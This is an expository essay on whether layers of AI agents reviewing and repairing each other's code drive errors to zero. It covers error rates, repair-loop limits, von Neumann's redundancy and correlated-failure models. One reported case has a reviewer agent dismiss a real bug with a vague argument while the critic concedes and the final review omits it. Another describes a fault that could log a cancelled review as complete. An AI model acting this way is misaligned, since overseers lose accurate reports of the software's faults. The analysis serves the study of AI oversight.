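# Whether AI agents that check other AI agents converge on correct software

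## What it means for agents to check agents, and what would count as convergence

A coding agent is a large language model (an AI system that produces text and code) running in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run programs, look at the results and try again. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines the term similarly and lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among its examples. Until recently, a person usually read an agent's code before it went into use, but some teams now leave much of that reading to other agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI whose roughly one million lines of code all came from Codex. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises them until every agent reviewer approves them. The engineers may read the changes but do not have to.

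The question is whether adding agents to check other agents' work reduces a program's errors to zero, reduces them to some level above zero, or sometimes increases them.

### One change, from request to release

*Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives a small example. A company runs one program for many customers, called tenants. To save time, the program keeps recent results in a cache, each under a key that contains the user's number but not the tenant's. User 7 at one firm and user 7 at another therefore share an entry, and one firm's data can leak to the other. Somebody asks an agent to fix the key.

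The agent that produces the code is the writer. It edits the file, adds a test, runs the test suite and reports that the fix is correct. A different model, the reviewer, then judges the work. It receives a record of the change and may read the rest of the code but not alter it. It returns three numbered findings. One blocks acceptance because users at two tenants can still collide, so the key must include the tenant's number. Another is that no test covers two tenants with the same user number, and the last is that the documentation should be clearer.

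The fixer changes the code in response to the review. In the slides, the writer also takes this role because only one agent may edit. It adds the tenant's number to the key and accepts the point about documentation, but it disputes the complaint about tests. It replies that an existing test creates user 7 under both tenants and fails when run against the old key. The reviewer checks this claim in the next round. If a blocking finding remains after the last permitted round, the disagreement goes to a person.

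A layer is any step that can stop, flag or change a piece of work before release. The reviewer and the test suite are both layers, but the test suite is a different kind. Its collision test fails against the old key regardless of how any model judges the code. An outside check is one whose result does not come from a model's judgment. The collision test only partly qualifies, because the writer also wrote the test.

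### Four arrangements

Gates in series make a change pass one check after another, such as tests, then a general reviewer, then a security reviewer. Their effect depends heavily on how each gate handles repeated attempts. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a gate that holds back an agent's action for lack of evidence, but lets it through after three holds. The gate raised the overall share of problems solved. In the few cases where it did harm, it let a wrong change through because the agent had tried enough times.

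Parallel reviewers read the same version separately, and a rule combines their verdicts. If a single objection blocks a change, they pass exactly the changes they would pass if they reviewed one after another and each could block the change. Under a majority rule, the others can outvote a lone reviewer who has found a real fault. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, compared several designs, including one in which three reviewers report separately and a fourth agent, the meta-reviewer, weighs their reports and decides.

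Voting among whole programs does not require reading them. Several writers each produce a complete program from the same specification, the statement of what the software must do. The system runs all the programs on the same input and returns the answer that most of them give. This method, called N-version programming, needs outputs that a machine can compare, and it masks a fault only as long as the programs that share the fault are outnumbered.

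A repair loop passes the reviewer's findings to a fixer and the result back to the reviewer until the reviewer approves. The OpenAI team works this way. Microsoft's *Reflection*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, has a coder and a reviewer exchange messages until the reviewer approves or they reach a maximum number of rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) includes a similar limit in its definition of a repair loop. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) observes that, in practice, the maximum number of rounds determines when a loop of writer and critic ends. The loop then returns its latest draft, finished or not, so the rule in the UT Austin slides is that reaching the limit certifies nothing.

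### False accepts and false rejects

A reviewer can accept wrong code (a false accept) or reject correct code (a false reject). *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) calls a false reject a "false negative" because it counts "correct" as the positive result. In papers that count "defect found" as positive, a "false negative" is a false accept.

A checker can avoid accepting any wrong code by refusing everything, and avoid refusing any correct code by approving everything, so a low rate for one error means little without the rate for the other. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten current models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones refused between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The test was hard because all the wrong samples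 were work that an agent had already submitted as finished.

Suppose, using round figures in the same range, that a writer gets 80 of 100 changes right. A reviewer that accepts 80% of wrong code releases 16 of the 20 bad changes. A stricter reviewer that rejects 60% of wrong code and 50% of correct code still releases 8 bad changes. It also sends the fixer 12 bad changes and 40 good ones, so more than three quarters of the changes the fixer receives were already correct.

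That can do worse than waste money, because fixers sometimes break working code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts that Codex had written with GPT-5.5, the revisions fixed 26 failing drafts and broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, they fixed 3 and broke 13.

Asking a reviewer to be more careful may only trade missed defects for wrongly refused code. Jin and Chen found that their models, most of them now old, refused more correct code when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Similarly, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found that reviewers given well-organised but unverified evidence caught more defects and also refused more good code. When reviewers were given results from running the official tests, however, five of six improved on both counts. Such tests do not exist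 for most new work, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the finding is an upper bound. It still suggests that reducing both kinds of error together requires new information about the program, which a sterner instruction does not supply.

### Three things called convergence

People who say that a group of agents "converges" may mean agreement, settling, or correctness. Here, agreement means that the agents stop objecting. Settling means that the error rate, the share of programs that are wrong, stops changing from round to round. Correctness means that the error rate settles at zero.

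Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, uses "convergence" to mean agreement. He had an agent rework 189 files of a large program, then had fresh sessions of the same agent compare the result with a written specification and correct whatever they found. He stopped when two passes in a row found nothing. The corrections per pass were 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0. The fifth pass found only 2 faults but the eighth found 13, so a rule of stopping at very few findings would have ended the process much too early. The fall from 10 to 0 at the end could equally mean that the program had no faults left or that the reviewer couldn't detect the ones that remained.

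The program worked when Abenhaïm first ran it, and he noticed no bugs in about thirty later sessions. He acknowledges that this does not rule out hidden defects, and his company makes the agent. Still, the case is decent evidence that agreement can coincide with a working program.

Agents can also agree for bad reasons. Qiu and Gill paired a reviewer with a critic assigned to challenge its review. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument that cited no code. The critic conceded, the two agents recorded agreement, and the final review left out the bug. The design with three reviewers that never communicate with each other caught the same bug. A lack of objections can be even weaker evidence than recorded agreement. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*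 (2026) reports a fault that could count a cancelled review as complete, so "no objections" could mean that nobody had looked.

A repair loop can stop improving a large collection of programs before all of them are correct. In each round the fixer mends some of the wrong programs and breaks some of the right ones, and the error rate levels off when the two numbers are equal. That level depends on the retention rate, the probability that correct code is still correct after a round, and the repair rate, the probability that wrong code becomes correct in a round. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) reports both rates for short competition programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit per round, on runs that began with a correct program, correct code became incorrect in 29% of rounds (a retention rate of 71%) and incorrect code became correct in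 6%. At those rates, repeated fixing makes a good collection of programs worse. When the same model rewrote whole files, on runs that began with an incorrect program, the repair rate was 10%, slightly higher than the 7% rate at which correct code became incorrect.

A single program may never stop changing. One of the programs in that experiment multiplied a total by the length of a stretch of text, which it computed as l − k + 1. In one round the model reported a bug and changed the expression to l − k. In the next it reported another bug and changed it back. Because the model always gave the same output for the same input and was given no record of earlier versions, the two edits would alternate forever. The explanation for the first edit even concluded that the length should be l − k + 1, the expression that the edit removed. Some of the cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues found alternated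 between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the user got working software depended on the round in which someone stopped the process. Across many such programs, the error rate could look steady even while individual programs kept changing.

Both models in the experiment were small and old, and neither could run tests. A fixer that remembered its past edits would presumably notice a two-step loop. But a lack of checks cannot fully explain the looping. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked a model as it repaired infrastructure code, the files that set up cloud servers and access permissions, against a list of named security checks. That model also cycled between versions that each satisfied a different part of the list, most often where the permissions were complicated.

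### The specification and what the user wanted

"Correct" has so far meant correct according to the specification, but the user may have wanted something else. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first version. If three writers all do so, a vote will be unanimous and a reviewer will have nothing to object to, but a user who meant the second version will have the wrong program.

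A more formal specification does not remove the problem. Lahiri discusses a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is right. Agents can help by finding good questions to ask the user. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and has the user choose the right output. Because the method depends on disagreement, it would miss a misreading that all the candidates share.

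In ordinary work, agents often have no full specification to check against. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 working sessions, notes that developers rarely supply one at the start and often change direction once they see what the agent has made. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes a gap between the specification the user intends and the one the agent infers. Part of that gap comes from things nobody wrote down. The software engineer Danjou, in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, mentions a customer who left because of an earlier version of a feature, and an agreement in a chat thread not to touch a module before a release. He no longer reads changes line by line but still makes a final pass for this kind of context.

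The UT Austin slides partly address the problem by letting a reviewer file a "premise" finding when the requested goal itself seems mistaken, separate from a "quality" finding about a defect in the work. A person then decides. The later stage of Abenhaïm's loop had no way to question the goal. An agent had written the specification, he had skimmed it, and seventeen passes then checked the code against that fixed text. After release, he changed his mind about one detail of the interface. More passes would not have found this problem, because the code matched the specification.

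Most experiments on agents use hidden tests as their oracle. Cuadron and Gupta state that their benchmark measures correctness against fixed tests, not against what a user intended. A pipeline that reached zero errors on such a measure could still deliver software that people did not want.

### Why more reviewers might help, and why they might not

Danjou makes the hopeful case that a writer has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer need only find one thing that deserves a second look. He therefore has many agents review every change, each told to break it in a different way, and expects at least one to notice a real problem even though none of them is reliable. Abenhaïm applies the same argument to repeated passes, saying that if they repeat often enough, no single pass has to be reliable. Both arguments assume that one reviewer or pass tends to notice what another has missed.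 They also assume that somebody can tell the real findings from the false alarms, which increase with the number of reviewers.

The contrary expectation is that reviewers will miss the same mistakes as the writer. Models learn from similar material by similar methods, and a reviewer built on the writer's own model may find a mistake plausible for the same reason the writer did. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly independent components fail from one shared cause. Cuadron and Gupta offer a hint that this worry also applies to models from different companies. They gave ten models the same 280 sequences of twenty programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of the sequences, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one sequence of either kind would be expected. The experiment tested writing code, not reviewing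 it, and some tasks are harder for every model. But shared difficulty does the same damage to a pipeline as a shared blind spot, because faults are concentrated in the tasks where reviewers are least able to catch them.

Danjou holds both views. He acknowledges that his reviewers share a base model and its blind spots, but he runs them anyway and ultimately relies on automatic checks that he wrote and read himself. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about how often a second reviewer catches a fault that the first one missed. If it does so about as often as the first reviewer catches faults in fresh code, each added reviewer removes a similar fraction of the remaining faults, but if it hardly ever does, more reviewers add almost nothing to the first.

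## What repeated checking and repair can achieve in theory

Suppose that each reviewer misses a bug with probability m, and that reviewers are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing the bug doesn't change the chance that another will. Then n reviewers all miss the bug with probability mⁿ. If m is 0.4, three reviewers together miss 6.4% of bugs, five miss about 1%, and ten miss about one in ten thousand. Adding reviewers can bring this probability as close to zero as a team wants, though never to exactly zero. Real reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, so the formula describes a best case.

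### Any flag or a majority

If a team acts on any single reviewer's flag, adding reviewers catches more wrong changes but also raises more false alarms. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 60% of wrong changes and flag 10% of correct ones. All three miss a wrong change with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the team catches 93.6% of wrong changes. But all three pass a correct change with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the team also flags 27.1% of correct changes.

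If the team acts only when a majority objects, it catches a wrong change when exactly two reviewers flag it or all three do. That has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. The same sum for correct changes, 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, gives a false alarm rate of 2.8%. For 100 changes, 20 of them wrong, the rules compare like this:

| The team acts when | Wrong changes caught | Correct changes flagged | Wrong changes released (of 20) | Correct changes sent to the fixer (of 80) |
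|---|---|---|---|---|
| its only reviewer flags | 60% | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| any of three flags | 93.6% | 27.1% | 1.3 | 21.7 |
| at least two of three flag | 64.8% | 2.8% | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| all three flag | 21.6% | 0.1% | 15.7 | 0.1 |

The majority rule catches hardly more errors than a single reviewer does, but it raises fewer false alarms. The any-flag rule catches nearly every error, though more than half of what it sends to the fixer was already correct.

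Majority voting also needs reviewers that are right more often than wrong. If each catches only 40% of wrong changes, a majority of three catches 35.2%, and larger panels catch even fewer. Lowering the threshold would fix this in theory. In a very large panel of independent reviewers, about 40% would flag a wrong change and about 10% would flag a correct one, so acting whenever a quarter of them object would separate the two almost perfectly. Real panels don't achieve this because their reviewers' errors aren't independent.

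### Where a repair loop settles

Unlike a filter, which only blocks changes, a repair loop also alters them. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the eventual result of repeated alteration. The paper covers models revising their own answers, but its algebra applies to any repeated process of review and repair.

Let A be the share of programs that are correct before a round, r the retention rate and s the repair rate. After the round, the correct programs come from two sources. Some were correct and stayed correct, which is a share A × r of the total. Others were wrong and the fixer mended them, which is a share (1 − A) × s. So

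new A = A × r + (1 − A) × s = (r − s) × A + s

The accuracy stops changing when the new A equals the old one. Call that value L. Solving L = (r − s) × L + s gives

L = s / (1 − r + s)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives

new A − L = (r − s) × (A − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from L by r − s, so after t rounds the distance is (r − s)ᵗ times its initial value. In all but two extreme cases, r − s lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the accuracy tends to L from any starting point.

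Suppose the retention rate is 0.95, the repair rate is 0.40 and the starting accuracy is 0.70. Accuracy rises to 0.665 + 0.120 = 0.785 after the first round and 0.832 after the second, and approaches a limit of 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889. A collection of programs that starts at 0.95 falls towards the same limit, reaching 0.923 after one round. Accuracy stays constant at the limit because the fixer breaks as many programs as it repairs. For example, if 800 of 900 programs are correct, the fixer breaks 5% of the 800 and repairs 40% of the other 100, which is 40 programs in each case.

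At the limit, the ratio of wrong programs to correct ones is (1 − r) / s, here one to eight. The share of correct programs approaches 1 only if retention is perfect (r = 1) and the repair rate s is above zero. With perfect retention, even a repair rate of 5% is eventually enough, because each round fixes 5% of the remaining wrong programs and breaks no correct ones. If retention stays at 0.95, the limit is only 0.952 even when every wrong program is repaired in each round. Raising retention to 0.99 and leaving the repair rate at 0.40 gives a higher limit, 0.976.

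It is harder for another round of checking and repair to help when the writer is already good. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the repair rate must exceed the damage rate, 1 − r, multiplied by A / (1 − A), where A is the share of work already correct. The multiplier is 3 when 75% of the work is correct and 19 when 95% is. At 95%, a fixer that breaks more than one in 19 correct programs does net harm even if it fixes every wrong one. Reitich applies the same accounting to a published test in which GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 school arithmetic problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the model must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

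Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the same limit separately in *MarkovScale* and built a system around it. The system estimates the two rates and the starting accuracy for each question, and skips further rounds when the starting accuracy exceeds the limit by more than a margin for modelling error.

### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues tested the formula over five rounds on some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. Five of the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the other three (Qwen-Max, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo) are now old. One dataset consisted of programming problems, and the others included school arithmetic, general knowledge and yes-or-no questions. In each round the model saw its previous answer and answered the question again, without outside feedback.

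Yang and colleagues measured both rates in a single round and used the formula to predict a curve for accuracy. The measured accuracy stayed close to that curve and approached the predicted limit without passing it. One model, Llama 3 8B, ended at the same accuracy whether it started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. When the researchers added "Are you sure?" to the prompt for arithmetic problems, the model abandoned correct answers and its accuracy fell to a limit below its starting point. The limit therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

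One experiment tested perfect retention by freezing each answer as soon as it was correct, and accuracy rose to 100%. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment used the answer key to decide when to freeze, and a model that judges its own work doesn't have one.

This is good evidence about short questions and small models, but weaker evidence about coding agents, which run tests, remember earlier attempts and work on much larger programs. Newer models still make new errors as well as corrections. *SIRIS* (2026) had models review their own judgements of simulation results. GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and 10 new errors, and GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and 15 new errors.

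### What constant rates hide

The rates for a collection are averages over its programs, and these averages can change as the easy cases are fixed. Suppose that 30% of programs are wrong, and that the fixer never breaks anything and repairs 40% of the wrong programs in the first round. The formula then predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. But the 40% could be an average over two groups of equal size, one that the fixer repairs 80% of the time and one that it can never repair. Accuracy would still rise to 82% in the first round, as the formula predicts, so a team that measured only that round could not detect the difference. In the second round, accuracy would reach 84.4% instead of the predicted 89.2%, and it would never exceed 85%.

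The model in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) counts the errors a verifier can detect separately from those it cannot. Each round of correction removes some of the detectable errors, but the undetectable ones remain, so the total never falls below their number. The paper treats what the verifier cannot detect as fixed, and describes this as its least realistic assumption.

Yang and colleagues checked for drift in one model, Llama 3 8B, and found both rates nearly constant from round to round. Reitich found that rates measured in one setting can predict accuracy less well in another. On arithmetic problems with different depths of nesting, average rates predicted the accuracy after revision to within 0.8 percentage points while the mix of depths stayed the same. When the mix shifted to a single depth, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points, and using separate rates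 for each depth roughly halved that error. The information given to the fixer also matters. When the small model Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also saw material that another model had written for the task.

The formula also assumes that a program's history does not matter, so two wrong programs are equally likely to be repaired however they came to be wrong. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) explicitly assumes this, and also that the rates are constant for a given problem. The assumption about history is reasonable when the model sees only the latest version. Even then, a program can alternate between correct and incorrect forever, as some did in the experiments of Wang-Lin and colleagues. This is one of the two extreme cases, with a retention rate of 0 and a repair rate of 1. Reitich tested the assumption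 by applying two different revision steps in sequence to the same problems. Combining the rates of the separate steps approximated the two-step result well on average, but was off by as much as 13 points in one group of problems.

Finally, the formula describes a loop that keeps revising every program, while a working team's loop usually stops once the reviewer approves. For example, a team might start with 100 programs, 70 of them correct, and one reviewer that catches 60% of wrong programs and flags 10% of correct ones. The fixer receives only flagged programs and, as before, keeps 95% of correct programs correct and repairs 40% of wrong ones. In the first round the reviewer approves 63 correct programs and 12 wrong ones, and none of these 75 is revised later. If the loop continues until the reviewer has approved every program, about 81 are correct and 19 are wrong.

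Perfect retention would barely change that result, because the reviewer accepted the errors that remain. Three independent reviewers with the any-flag rule would reduce the 19 remaining errors to about 5, but would require more repair. A loop that stops on approval could therefore reach zero errors only if the reviewer never accepted faulty code, however careful the fixer is.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

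Computer engineers faced a similar problem when their machines ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether unreliable parts could make a reliable machine. Each of his components takes a few yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output, which is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else in the machine.

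His first example is a memory cell that passes its stored signal back to itself in every cycle. Each time, it flips the signal with probability ε, whether the signal is right or wrong. This is the repair loop with a retention rate of 1 − ε and a repair rate of ε, so the probability that the signal is right approaches one half, which is no better than chance.

His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and pass their outputs through a component that returns the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. This is the majority rule from the review example: with η = 0.4 it gives 0.352, the share of wrong changes that escape. But the voting component can fail too, so the new error is

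new η = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

The effect of repeating the step depends on ε. If ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards one half, however good the copies were at the start. If ε is below one sixth and the copies start out right more often than wrong, the error settles slightly above ε. For example, a voter that fails 8% of the time leaves a final error of about 10%. Voting can therefore bring the error down almost to the voter's own failure rate, but never below it.

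A whole computer is harder to protect, because most of its components combine different signals instead of comparing copies of one signal, and errors accumulate as the signals are combined. Von Neumann's proof for complete machines requires ε to be below 0.0073. It also requires an impractical number of parts, because the number roughly triples with each step of the calculation. For a calculation 160 steps deep, von Neumann put it somewhat above the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

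To get below the failure rate of a single part, his second design carries each signal on a bundle of many lines instead of relying on a single output. The bundle is read as yes if at least 93% of its lines are active and as no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the lines and recombines them so that most of those that disagree with the majority switch to match it.

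With components that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction is about 3% for bundles of 1,000 lines and less than one in 100,000 for bundles of 5,000. A computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors would need about 14,000 lines for every original one. Redundancy can therefore achieve any desired level of reliability, but it requires much more hardware. It also works only if the component failure rate stays below a threshold, here 1.07%, above which no bundle is large enough.

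The exact threshold depends on the design, but some threshold is unavoidable. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) describes a proof by Pippenger about circuits that use each intermediate result only once. Such circuits cannot carry out every computation if their components have at most k inputs and each component fails independently with probability 1/2 − 1/(2k) or more. For components with three inputs, this probability is one third.

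All these constructions need errors to be independent, as von Neumann acknowledged. Without independence, he could guarantee only that the majority component's error is at most ε + 3η, a bound that grows at every step. The second design shuffles its lines because three lines that branch from one line carry the same error, and a vote among them cannot correct it. He also warned that where outputs feed back into inputs, a machine may preserve its own mistakes. He called a constant failure rate unrealistic, since a component may fail more often on some inputs than on others, or change with time.

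### When the decoder makes mistakes

Von Neumann's numerical thresholds do not transfer directly to agents. A reviewer that misses 40% of bugs would be too unreliable to serve as one of his components, but a team can count its reviewers' votes with an ordinary program that practically never miscounts. With a perfect counter, independent reviewers need only be right more than half the time for their majority vote to become more reliable as their number grows. Combining the reports becomes unreliable again when an agent does it, as the meta-reviewer does in one of Qiu and Gill's designs. If that agent reverses the right verdict in 10% of cases, whatever the reports contain, adding reviewers cannot bring the final error rate below 10%.

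The same distinction limits the comparison with error-correcting codes. The sender adds redundant symbols to a message by a fixed rule, in the simplest case by sending every symbol three times, and a decoder uses them to recover the message after noise has damaged it. Textbook results usually assume that the decoder works perfectly. Gács (1986) explains that when the whole machine is fallible, stored information decays and needs active maintenance by parts that also fail.

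A perfect decoder leaves an undamaged message unchanged, so its retention rate is 1. A reviewer and a fixer are not guaranteed to leave correct software unchanged. Comparing them to codes assumes a retention rate of 1, the one property that a limit of zero errors depends on.

A team can bring a repair loop closer to it with a mechanical rule, such as rejecting any revision that fails a test the old version passed. Suppose this rule blocked nine in ten of the harmful revisions in the earlier example, but also a quarter of the helpful ones. Retention would rise from 0.95 to 0.995, the repair rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and the limit would rise from 0.889 to 0.984. The gain depends on correct tests. *ExeCRE* (2026), a study of models that correct their own code, reports that two existing methods often flagged programs that were already correct. One method's accuracy stayed below its starting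 point throughout. The paper's own method discards tests that come from reference programs it classifies as unreliable, and it avoided that early drop in accuracy.

Error-correcting codes have another advantage over software, because the original message is correct by definition and the decoder only has to recover it. When three agents write a program from the same specification, each is trying to produce a correct version that nobody has yet.

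## How shared errors limit the value of extra layers

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of bugs survive all three. Now suppose each reviewer still misses 20%, but 10% of all bugs are invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer misses all of these and one in nine of the others, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. If misses among the other bugs are independent, the share that survives three reviewers is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 10%.

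Reviewing agents will not flag a bug if they all misread the request in the same way as the agent that wrote the code, as could happen with Lahiri's request to remove duplicates.

Even when reviewers share weaknesses, the proportion of bugs that survive can keep falling towards zero as more reviewers are added. Suppose that bugs range from obvious to almost impossible to spot, but none is completely invisible. Let the chance that a reviewer misses a given bug be u⁴, where u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across bugs. A reviewer again misses 20% of bugs on average, but the proportion that survives n reviewers is 1 / (1 + 4n), which falls slowly.

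| Reviewers | Bugs that survive if misses are independent | If 10% of bugs are invisible | If difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically none | 10.0% | 0.25% |

The last two columns are the same in the rows for one and two reviewers. A team that knew only how often each reviewer misses a bug, and how often two of them miss the same one, therefore couldn't tell whether adding reviewers would eventually remove nearly all the errors or always leave a tenth of them. To find out, it would have to test larger panels on bugs already known from another source, such as failures in use.

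*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) defines a blind spot as a defect that one reviewer model misses and another catches. Counting blind spots is a good way to measure what a second model adds, but it excludes bugs that both models miss, and the error floor depends on those bugs.

### Why separately written programs fail together

The standard explanation of shared errors comes from work on N-version programming, or voting among separately written programs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

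They imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of that population whose programs give a wrong answer on x. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². On that one input, the failures are independent. For an input picked at random, the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, which is

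average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much θ differs between inputs and can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

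For example, suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. One program fails on 0.5% of inputs on average, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005² = 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. Adding a second program therefore only halves the failure rate, instead of dividing it by 200. The first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the second program is also more likely to fail on hard inputs.

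A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. If θ were 0.5 on every input, the programs would fail half the time but independently, whereas the programs in the example are right 99.5% of the time but fail together far more often than independent programs would. The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair might never fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing conclusions from one pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses.

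The same algebra applies to reviewers if bugs take the place of inputs and θ is the chance that a randomly chosen review misses a given bug. A bug that every review misses has a θ of 1. How hard a bug is to find depends on the review method as well as on the bug. A bug that is hard to see by reading the code may be obvious when someone runs the code. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the equivalent point about programs.

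### When a larger majority makes things worse

Eckhardt and Lee used their model mainly to study majority votes. In one example, all programs handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they made up these figures as an illustration.

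Adding versions still lowers the failure rate in that example, but in other cases it can raise it. If more than half of the population fails on an input, a larger panel is more likely to get that input wrong. As the panel grows, its failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which θ is above one half, plus half the share on which θ is exactly one half. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added, although it stays below that of a single program.

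Shared errors matter when a team chooses how to combine its reviewers' verdicts. In the example where difficulty varies smoothly, about 16% of bugs have a θ above one half, and a very large panel that decides by majority would miss all of them. That is only slightly better than a single reviewer, who misses 20%. If one objection is enough to block a change, adding reviewers eventually catches every bug with a θ below 1, which in this example is all of them. But each added reviewer can also object to correct code, as described earlier.

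### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If the two methods have difficulties θA and θB, then

chance that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

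The covariance is positive if what is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other, and negative if it tends to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods could in principle do better than if they failed independently.

Suppose bugs come in two equally common kinds. Method A misses 10% of the first and 50% of the second, and method B misses 50% of the first and 10% of the second. Each method misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent, 9% of bugs would survive both. Only 5% do, because the fraction of each kind that survives both is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Using method A twice would leave 13%, the average of 0.1² and 0.5².

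Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the model to ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to code review. They doubted that separately written programs would often fail together less than they would if their failures were independent, but thought that different ways of finding faults could plausibly miss the same faults less often than independence would predict.

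The data came from an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters taught one group of computer science students to check code by reading it and another to test it by running it. They put eight faults into each of two programs. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. In the second program, some faults were hard for one group and easy for the other. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

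Littlewood and colleagues used these proportions to estimate how many faults would remain after two people had worked on each program:

| Faults that remain | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One checker and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does better on the second program than it would if the two people's errors were independent, and slightly worse than that on the first, where it still beats two people who use the same method. The advantage of mixing methods grows with the number of people. By the same arithmetic, ten checkers would leave 2.7% of the faults in the second program, while five checkers and five testers would leave about 0.05%.

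The estimates assume that whether the checker finds a given fault doesn't affect the tester's chances of finding it. The evidence is also limited to students and sixteen faults. More importantly, the experimenters chose faults that either method could in principle detect, excluding bugs that both would miss. The results support mixing methods but can't show whether errors would ever reach zero.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that if checking twice with method A would leave the same share of faults as checking twice with method B, then checking once with each leaves no larger a share, and normally a smaller one. But if one method is much weaker than the other, using the stronger one twice may find more faults than using each once.

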